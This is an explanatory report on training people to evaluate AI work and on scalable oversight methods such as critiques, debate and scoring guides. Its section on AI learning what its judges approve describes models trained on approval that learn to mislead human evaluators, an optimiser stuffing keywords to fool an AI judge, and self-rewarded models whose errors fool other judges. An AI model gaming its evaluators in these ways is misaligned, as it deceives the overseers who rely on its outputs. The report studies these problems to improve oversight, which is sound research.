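The most deceptive assertion was about a program that returns the elements two lists share, each only once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the assertion was true only if the program returned [1, 1], keeping the repeated 1 from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it rejected it, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same program accepted it. The examples in the program's documentation had no repeats in the first list, so anyone who checked the assertion against them would have found nothing wrong.

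In a follow-up study, ten programmers described their thinking aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually found an input that would break it. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. A short lesson could teach people to try awkward inputs such as repeated values and empty lists, though they would still need to read enough code to work out the result. The experiment gives no reason to expect more years of ordinary programming to teach this habit.

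### Answering a question and judging an answer

GPQA, a test published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, is often used as evidence that non-specialists can't supervise AI systems. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists designed to be hard to look up. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Specialists got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes.

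GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 GPQA questions when the benchmark came out. Models have since outscored the specialists, so comparing how well people answer the questions no longer shows who could check the models' answers.

Judging a worked answer is a different task from producing one. A judge can look up a formula, repeat a calculation, or notice that two steps contradict each other, even if she could never have found the solution herself. But a fluent explanation can persuade her of a wrong answer that she would not have chosen on her own. GPQA measured neither effect, because people answered the questions without seeing a solution to judge.

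The scores do show how badly judges can do when they solve the problem themselves and compare answers. The table assumes a model that gets 90% of such questions right and a judge who flags its answer whenever it differs from her own. It also assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's and are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

| Judge's own accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
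|---|---|---|
| 34% (non-specialist) | 78% | 66% |
| 74% (specialist) | 91% | 26% |

The non-specialist's flags carry very little information, since someone guessing at random would flag 75% of right and wrong answers alike. Even the specialist would flag 325 of every 1,000 answers, and 234 of those flags would be mistaken. In practice she would probably do worse, because she and the model are likely to fail on the same hard questions. Once a model is more accurate than its judges, they need to find faults in its reasoning instead of trusting their own answers.

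### Does practice help?

The clearest evidence on practice comes from a different task, telling AI writing from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed 780 people short stories, news articles and recipes written by people or by an AI model. Those who saw texts from GPT-3, a leading model at the time, were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

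The researchers then gave another 1,170 people one of three kinds of brief training. Written advice raised accuracy to 52%, three practice texts with explanations raised it to 55%, and three pairs of texts to compare raised it to 53%. Only the improvement from the practice texts was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After the practice texts, people commented more on what a text said and less on its grammar and style, but this better focus made them only slightly more accurate.

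Some people have become very good at recognizing AI-written text without any formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave nine people 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by an AI model. The four who never used AI tools for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they could barely tell the two apart. The five frequent users flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. The frequent users then judged four more sets of 60, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

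People who used AI tools for writing had learned which features AI models overuse, including words such as "crucial" and "testament", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. People who didn't use these tools tended to look for the wrong things. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected human authors to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI.

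The two studies differ in the texts they used as well as in their evaluators' experience. The AI texts in the earlier study continued samples of human writing and stopped soon after 100 words, while the later study used whole articles of up to 1,000 words, which offer more clues. But all nine people in the later study judged the same first set of articles, so text length can't explain the gap between that study's two groups.

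Selection may explain part of this result, because people who edit AI text for a living may have been unusually careful readers to begin with. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Russell and colleagues first noticed one frequent AI user who did extremely well, then recruited four people with similar backgrounds, and all four also did well.

Frequent users probably improve partly because they know where the text came from. Someone who asks an AI system for drafts and edits them, perhaps several times a day, knows that AI wrote them. People who come across AI text online usually don't know whether AI wrote it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research by Chein and colleagues in which greater exposure to mixed human and AI content did not improve detection.

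An experiment in the Czech Republic tested the value of such labels more directly. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people 17 pairs of passages, each pair with one passage by a person and one by the AI model GPT-4o. They told a randomly chosen group the correct answer after every pair. This group was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the rest. The group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the odds for the rest did not rise.

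Feedback also improved calibration. People who got feedback did best when they felt most certain, while those who got none did worse than chance when they felt most certain, apparently because they were sticking to mistaken ideas about how AI writes. The improvement came within a single session, and the experiment did not include a later test.

As with AI-generated faces, a cue learned from one system can also mislead people about the next. One of the five frequent users caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% after the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro. The newer model used more contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human author. When the researchers also told the model to avoid the readers' favourite clues, the same person caught none. The other four still caught at least 87%.

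### Authorship and quality

People can spot AI writing without judging whether it is any good. A developer checking 1,000 answers from an AI system already knows that an AI wrote them, and needs to find the 100 that are flawed. A reader who recognises AI writing by the word "crucial" will recognise all 1,000, including the 900 sound ones. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy, because it did not seem to be an important clue for their readers.

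Recognising AI style can distort a judgement of quality. In the writing experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers were less likely to prefer an excerpt if an automatic detector identified it as AI-written. The detector identified 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions and examples, which the readers mostly rejected, but only 3% of those from models trained on the author's works, which they mostly preferred.

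Some of the signs that fiction was written by AI are also flaws in the writing. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the trained readers' preferences. But a cliché in a medical answer is poor evidence that the dose is wrong, so an evaluator who has learned to dislike AI style may mark down accurate answers and pass inaccurate ones that sound more human.

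Still, the detection studies suggest that people can drop false beliefs quickly when someone tells them the right answer after each attempt. As with faces, though, authorship labels are far easier to get than reliable verdicts on expert work.

### How far specialists agree

People trained to match specialists' verdicts can't be much more consistent than the verdicts themselves. In medicine, the largest source of evidence on how consistent those verdicts are is HealthBench, a set of tests that OpenAI released in 2025. Doctors read AI answers to health questions and decided whether each answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors.

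The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had only two doctors, and the doctors judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time. Two doctors giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the observed 22.5% implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

If two doctors agree on 77.5% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time. A trainee with perfect judgement would therefore agree with any one doctor on only 87% of cases. A trainee who agreed with a doctor on 78% of cases would do so about as often as a second doctor does.

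Training doctors to be equally strict would barely improve their agreement, because differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion being judged accounted for 16%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case or on chance. Doctors agreed most about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. This pattern arises partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the same verdicts, but a smaller effect remained in a check that left out each doctor's own verdict.

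Better questions might slightly reduce disagreement among doctors. The odds of disagreement were 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when it was clear. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no detectable difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

A Japanese successor, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), found somewhat higher agreement. Two physicians' verdicts on 911 items agreed at a kappa of 0.51. Their balanced F1, which weights criteria met and not met equally, was 0.76, compared with 0.73 among the original doctors on overlapping English cases. After adjudication, the final verdicts matched one physician's at 0.86 and the other's at 0.90. Adjudicated verdicts are therefore a better target for trainees than one doctor's opinion, although these scores are probably slightly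 inflated because the physicians' own verdicts fed into the final ones.

Specialists in other professions also disagree often about AI work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal work, nursing and engineering. Graders from the relevant occupation compared an AI system's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. A grader's verdict, *H*, counts as 1 for preferring the AI work, 0 for preferring the human work, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

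1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

so two graders who disagree completely score 0, and a tie against a clear preference scores 0.5. The average was 71%. Two graders who each tossed a coin between the two pieces of work would score 50%.

These graders took their time, spending more than an hour on average on each comparison, for tasks that take a professional about seven hours. They agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As AI work gets closer to the professional standard, specialists' verdicts may become a less consistent guide for training newcomers.

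This limit applies only where specialists' opinions are the reference standard. In the assertion experiment, where the right answer followed from logic, newcomers could in principle learn to outperform the programmers, who missed half of the errors.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained newcomers to judge specialist AI work over days or weeks and tracked their accuracy. The Czech experiment comes closest, but it lasted one session and tested judgments of authorship. The comparisons of specialists with the public show how well people judge without training, but provide almost no evidence about how fast they could improve.

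Some studies ask experts and non-experts different questions, so they can't measure how far apart the two groups' judgments are at the start. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten members of the public rated the same AI answers to 30 health questions. The physicians rated medical accuracy and potential harm, while the public rated how trustworthy, practical and easy to understand the answers were.

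A useful experiment would, for example, recruit people with no legal training and randomly assign half of them to practise judging AI-written memos with feedback. It would measure both groups' hit rates and false alarm rates on new memos after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and compare them with lawyers' rates on the same memos. A final test on memos from a newer model would show whether the skill transferred.

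Cost may be one reason such experiments are rare. If three lawyers each spent an hour on each of 200 memos, at the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered some attorneys, the reference verdicts alone would cost $240,000. Planting known errors in sound memos would be cheaper but less realistic. Starting with code would also be cheaper, because researchers can often show that a claim about code is wrong by running the code on a well-chosen input, without paying experts to judge the claim.

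## What happens when AI learns what its judges approve?

Developers who train a model on human verdicts repeatedly adjust it towards whatever its judges approve. If the judges favour long, fluent or confident answers, the model will produce more of them, whether or not they are more accurate. An exam marker who is too generous to long answers doesn't have this effect, because next year's pupils won't know who will mark them or what that person likes. A useful cue that evaluators learn in a short course can therefore stop working after the model's next round of training.

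### How a cue loses its value

The evaluators in the earlier example mark down legal memos that cite cases without page numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 memos are flawed, and page numbers are missing from 70% of the flawed memos and 10% of the sound ones. An evaluator who flags every memo without page numbers approves the other 840.

The developer then trains the model to win her approval. Fixing all 100 flaws would raise approval from 84% to 90%, if the repaired memos lacked page numbers as often as other sound ones. Adding page numbers to 95% of all memos, flawed or sound, would be easier and would raise approval to 95% without improving the legal reasoning.

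| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed memos | 100 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Memos approved | 840 | 950 |
| Flawed memos among those approved | 30 (3.6%) | 95 (10%) |
| Correct verdicts | 88% | 86% |

The evaluator now does no better than someone who flags memos at random. Yet approval has risen, false alarms have halved, and the share of correct verdicts has hardly changed. A developer who tracked only approval would conclude the memos had improved.

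Real training would rarely ruin a cue this completely, because evaluators use several cues and the model may also get better at the work. Some cues are also hard to fake. A program that passes a thorough set of tests is probably correct, but a model can easily sound confident when it is wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which the judge was an AI system that gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. An automated optimiser began wrapping every explanation in stock phrases full of those keywords. The phrases added no meaning, but the pass rate rose from 23% to 80%.

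### An early experiment with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a model on people's preferences. The researchers trained small models to win approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without saying which were which.

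In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though the passage would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

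Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. For the reading task, one scorer imitated people's verdicts on that task, and another imitated their general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. People gave all the verdicts in the table.

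| Task | Hit rate: before → after | Wrong verdicts overall: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific scorer | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, general scorer | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were barely more accurate. The hit rates come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the drop.

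Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. Each evaluator first completed ten practice items, and Wen and colleagues then dropped 10 of the 45 recruits for the reading task and 10 of the 20 for programming. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes judging them.

The trained models' errors were harder to spot. Before training, a model might argue for one answer and end up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one programming example, the untrained model's code was organised clearly enough for an evaluator to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed 33% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but its code was tangled and it passed all three tests the evaluator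 wrote.

When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and evaluators' hit rates fell much less, which suggests that the choice of reward caused most of the harm. But rewarding correctness can also make work harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

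### An objection to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the reading task and reported that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorers were not given the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

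When the critics repeated the training with the general scorer, a newer model and full passages, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely improved. However, it no longer fell as the scores rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would have caught more or fewer of the errors that remained.

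The critics' objections to the programming task are milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The original researchers reply that they deliberately withheld the passages from the scorer because real evaluators lack the time to check long documents.

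The critics are probably right that the reading results exaggerate the effects of ordinary training, but those results may be a better guide to what happens when AI is trained on newcomers' verdicts. A newcomer who judges a legal memo without knowing the law is like a scorer that has never seen the passage, because both can judge only how convincing the argument sounds.

### Later evidence from AI judges

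Much of the newer work uses AI judges, which are cheaper than people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it according to its own verdicts rather than an answer key. The setup suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy at about 20% throughout training. The published figures imply that the judge's hit rate fell from 35% to 9%, while its false alarm rate stayed at about 4%.

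The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training, including larger models and models from other developers. A panel of three judges that required unanimous approval still approved 55% of the wrong answers.

A judge's approval can mislead even when the AI hasn't been trained to win it. In another test, Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and let an AI judge choose its favourite. The judge approved nearly all of its favourites, but only 29% of them worked, about the same share as for programs picked at random. A company that generates several answers and keeps the one its evaluators like best could have the same problem.

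One remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when its instructions only told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, and on programming problems it made the weakest judge worse. The remedy would offer little to newcomers judging work they can't do.

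### Confidence after a short course

Evaluators could limit the damage if they noticed that their cues had stopped working, but beginners may be especially bad at this. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports four experiments in which people learned from experience to make uncertain judgements, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Participants did not start out overconfident, but after only a few cases they formed mistaken theories about how to do the task, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Later cases contradicted the theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved.

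A short lesson can have a similar effect. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) gave 86 American undergraduates descriptions of patients and four possible diagnoses for each. One group received no help, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. The students then did a second set of cases in which they could ask for more symptoms before choosing a diagnosis.

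| | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy, first set | 16 points | 33 points | 6 points |
| Confidence minus accuracy, second set | 19 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more symptoms at first chance | 60% | 42% | 60% |

The five-minute group was the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more information. It was also nine points less accurate than the other groups on the first set, which explains about half of the difference in overconfidence on that set between it and the group that had no sheet. Accuracy did not differ significantly on the second set. The sample was small, and the students never learned whether their diagnoses were right, but the result is a good reason to let evaluators keep their scoring guide while they work.

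These findings are easy to confuse with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most because they lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes. In the original research, people in the bottom quarter on a logic test scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th on average.

The Dunning–Kruger pattern can appear even if everyone has equally good insight into their own ability. If everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter will look very overconfident and the top quarter will look modest. Luck adds to the effect, because someone who has a bad day scores low and so appears to have overestimated themselves. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) also accounts for the pattern statistically.

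McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the original explanation of the Dunning–Kruger pattern on 151 students and graduates solving visual puzzles. The weaker performers were less confident than the stronger ones. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, but this did not cause the pattern, which came almost entirely from differences in participants' scores.

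This criticism means that a developer shouldn't assume the weakest evaluators are the most confident. It doesn't refute the experiments on beginners, which followed the same people as they learned instead of ranking them by skill. The greater danger is that evaluators finish a short course just when their confidence has grown faster than their accuracy. A course could check for this by measuring trainees' calibration, which improved in the Czech experiment on AI writing when participants received feedback after each verdict.

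Even well-calibrated evaluators can become overconfident when the model changes. Someone who was right about 90% of the memos she felt sure of last month may feel just as sure about a new model's memos, because they contain all the cues she learned to trust.

### Retraining evaluators on new errors

One response is to retrain evaluators whenever the errors change. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with AI judges, alternating between training a small model to judge maths solutions and training a much larger one to write them. The larger model sometimes had to write correct solutions that the judge would accept, and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the judge on a mixture that included the latest errors.

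The judges became harder to fool, and larger judges resisted longer than smaller ones. The correct solutions also became easier for people to check in 45 seconds. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The paper leaves a full test with people to future work.

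This retraining depended on the researchers knowing the answer to every problem, which let them identify new errors automatically. For legal memos, a lawyer has to find the new errors before anyone can teach evaluators to recognise them. The lawyer has to search the memos that evaluators approved, because the flagged ones contain the errors that evaluators already catch.

In the invented example, 95 of the 950 approved memos are flawed after training. A lawyer would have to read about 200 of them to find 20 flawed ones for a new course. At an hour per memo, that is five weeks of full-time work. If only 1% of the approved memos were flawed, the search would take about a year, and the developer might have released several new models by then. Newcomers might need only an afternoon to learn from the 20 examples, so the total time depends mostly on how long the lawyer takes to find them.

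Twenty examples may also be too few. The AI judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers had used to adjust it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54. A developer who retrains evaluators should therefore test them on errors that were not in the course.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting for evaluators' mistakes instead of retraining the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator approves a memo because she wrongly believes that the cited case supports it. A developer who knew what she believed could infer that she values well-supported arguments, without concluding that the memo's argument is well supported. The proposal is still preliminary, and developers would instead face the difficult task of working out what evaluators wrongly believe.

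Developers can also keep a cue useful for longer by leaving some evaluators' verdicts out of training and using them only to test finished models. The model then gets no direct reward for pleasing those evaluators. But errors that fool one group may fool another, as they did with the AI judges, so a lawyer would still need to check a sample of the memos that the test group approved.

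## How far can assistance replace training?

Evaluators who need retraining after every new model may never catch up with its errors. A developer can instead try to make the evaluators' task easier, for example by having another AI system point out possible faults. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't reliably judge unaided. These methods still require the evaluator to decide something, such as which of two experts to believe, so they save training time only if that decision is easier to learn than judging the output directly.

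### Critiques

The simplest form of help is a critique, a list of possible faults that an AI system writes for the evaluator to read alongside the work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to criticise AI-written code. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless".

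But the models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with them caught about as many bugs as the models did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors apparently helped mainly by rejecting false reports, which is easier than finding bugs but still requires the ability to read code. A newcomer who can't read code might accept the false reports along with the real ones.

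Specialists also miss many of an assistant's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that evaluates videos of teaching. Experts checked its evaluations, some of which contained planted errors, and caught 44% of the errors while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct evaluations. The errors did little harm because the experts mostly kept their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions went in the wrong direction. A newcomer without a firm opinion may be easier to mislead.

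A critique can also lead an evaluator to the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a legal memo omits the decisive precedent, but the critique instead flags a date that is correct. An evaluator who believes the critique will rightly reject the memo, but she will also reject the next sound memo that receives a similar criticism. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers check whether a judge has found the real fault. It contains answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with the actual errors marked by experts.

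### Debate

When two AI systems debate, the judge doesn't have to find the flaws in either argument, because each system is more likely to win if it points out the other's. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported some of the best early results with human judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read, while the AI debaters could read and quote them. Software confirmed which quotations were genuine.

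Two later studies tested people on real-world facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, and about half of their participants began with a false belief about the topic.

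All three studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy without and with help.

| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

A single adviser that is wrong can talk many people out of correct answers. In the COVID-19 study, people who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue against it kept that answer only 49% of the time. With debate, people changed correct answers less often, and their confidence better predicted their accuracy.

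The newest result, from Carro and colleagues, is weaker than it first appears. Judges in the debate group were right 58% of the time after three short arguments from each side, when guessing would give 50%. The published percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 heard a single adviser. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. The debate group improved by a statistically significant amount, but it had started well below the other group.

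The verified quotations probably contributed to the much higher accuracy in the science-fiction study. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judges only had to weigh genuine passages against each other, which most careful readers can do. In a legal debate, the judge would still have to decide whether a genuine quotation supports the argument.

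These results don't show that newcomers can judge debates well without training. Khan and colleagues trained 30 recruits, kept the 21 who did best in a trial, and gave them five weeks of practice rounds before the main test. During the test they withheld feedback so that the judges would not keep learning. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate. We therefore still don't know how much, or how quickly, people improve at judging debates.

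It is also unclear whether debate will keep working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a similar earlier study, found that greater skill made the judge more accurate when it belonged to debaters but less accurate when it belonged to a single adviser. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, including debate, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

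*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate requires a capable judge, much as Irving and Askell suspected. It proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that a weaker judge can check. Two systems that disagree about a legal memo might find that their disagreement depends on whether a later court overturned a particular case, which a newcomer could look up. This would help less when the disagreement is about how to interpret the case.

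### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Debate can also easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers will be right more often than the judges in the science-fiction study. Assistance with such a system is useful only if it helps people reject wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But on questions of factual knowledge, Recchia and colleagues found that people talked to the model less when they got the answer right, sending an average of 4.5 messages per conversation, compared with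 5.6 when they got it wrong.

People could have achieved the original result by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which requires no skill at judging the model's reasoning. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model's accuracy is 60% both on those questions and on the rest. Together they will get 72% right (30% + 70% × 60%), more than either would alone. If the model's accuracy is 98%, she raises the total only to 98.6%, so the strategy helps less as models improve.

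This explanation fits the data but isn't proven, since people may have talked longer about questions they found harder. The pattern recurred when the original researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model. It did not appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and could rarely have known the answers already.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually right and could ask it questions for as long as they liked. Half first read its arguments for both answers.

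| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |

People were right about 55% of the time unaided and 71% of the time with the model's help, but they would have done better by accepting its original answer every time. Recchia and colleagues report 72 cases in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one chance to do this, which implies a success rate of about 38%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that people also rejected roughly 18% of the model's correct answers.

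Reading both sides helped people when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Reading both sides also made people's final probability estimates less accurate overall.

Participants had much more time in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. After reading each answer, the freelancers researched it online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours in total. Half also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

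The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The difference was not significant. The model was right 75% of the time, so after 16 hours of research, neither group was more accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in right answers more. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants took a lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One who struggled to understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

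The list of research questions was part of the problem. When an answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the truth. To pick out the questions that mattered, participants needed some of the expertise they lacked.

The experiments tested only simple kinds of help on questions with two possible answers, and Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about stronger methods such as longer debates. The results do suggest that it is worth teaching evaluators to decide, before starting, what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions did something similar when they looked for an input that would break the code.

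### Scoring guides for AI output

Experts can also help in advance by writing down what a good answer must contain, as they do for exam markers. Researchers usually test such guides with AI graders, which are cheaper than people. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote guides for grading AI-generated research papers before seeing the papers. The researchers then compared an automated grader's verdicts with the scientists' own.

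| What the scientists judged | Share of their points the guide covered | Agreement on those points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the conditions set for it | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 89% | 69% |

The guide worked perfectly for requirements the scientists could state beforehand, and worst for the judgements that usually matter most in science.

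Results in medicine are similar. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that AI graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reported 80% agreement between an AI grader and three cancer experts. For comparison, the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed with each other on 76% of the criteria.

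These percentages depend heavily on the reference standard. In one reviewed study, an AI grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreement also varies with what the grader has to judge. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) found a kappa of nearly 0.6 between an AI grader and human reviewers on whether public health answers were complete, but near zero on whether they were factually consistent. A guide that lists what an answer should include can't also list every false statement the answer might make.

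Guides are particularly useful against work that looks better than it is. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested AI graders on mathematical proofs. Without a model solution and mark scheme, a grader overscored proofs that deserved two points or fewer by an average of 1.7 points. Sixteen of the 20 largest disagreements involved polished proofs with fundamental errors. But *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) points out that new theorems come with neither a model solution nor a mark scheme.

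Guides spread expert effort across many answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an AI grader to apply 41,180 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation, to 3,474 of Google's AI health answers. It is unclear whether human newcomers could apply such guides as well as specialists do, because these studies tested AI graders, which had already been trained on a lot of medicine and mathematics. A newcomer could probably check whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, but might not recognise a dangerous drug combination unless the guide named it.

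### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that even specialists can't check the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis.

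The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field. The developer picks a field at random and asks its specialist whether that field's option is correct. A "yes" reveals the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

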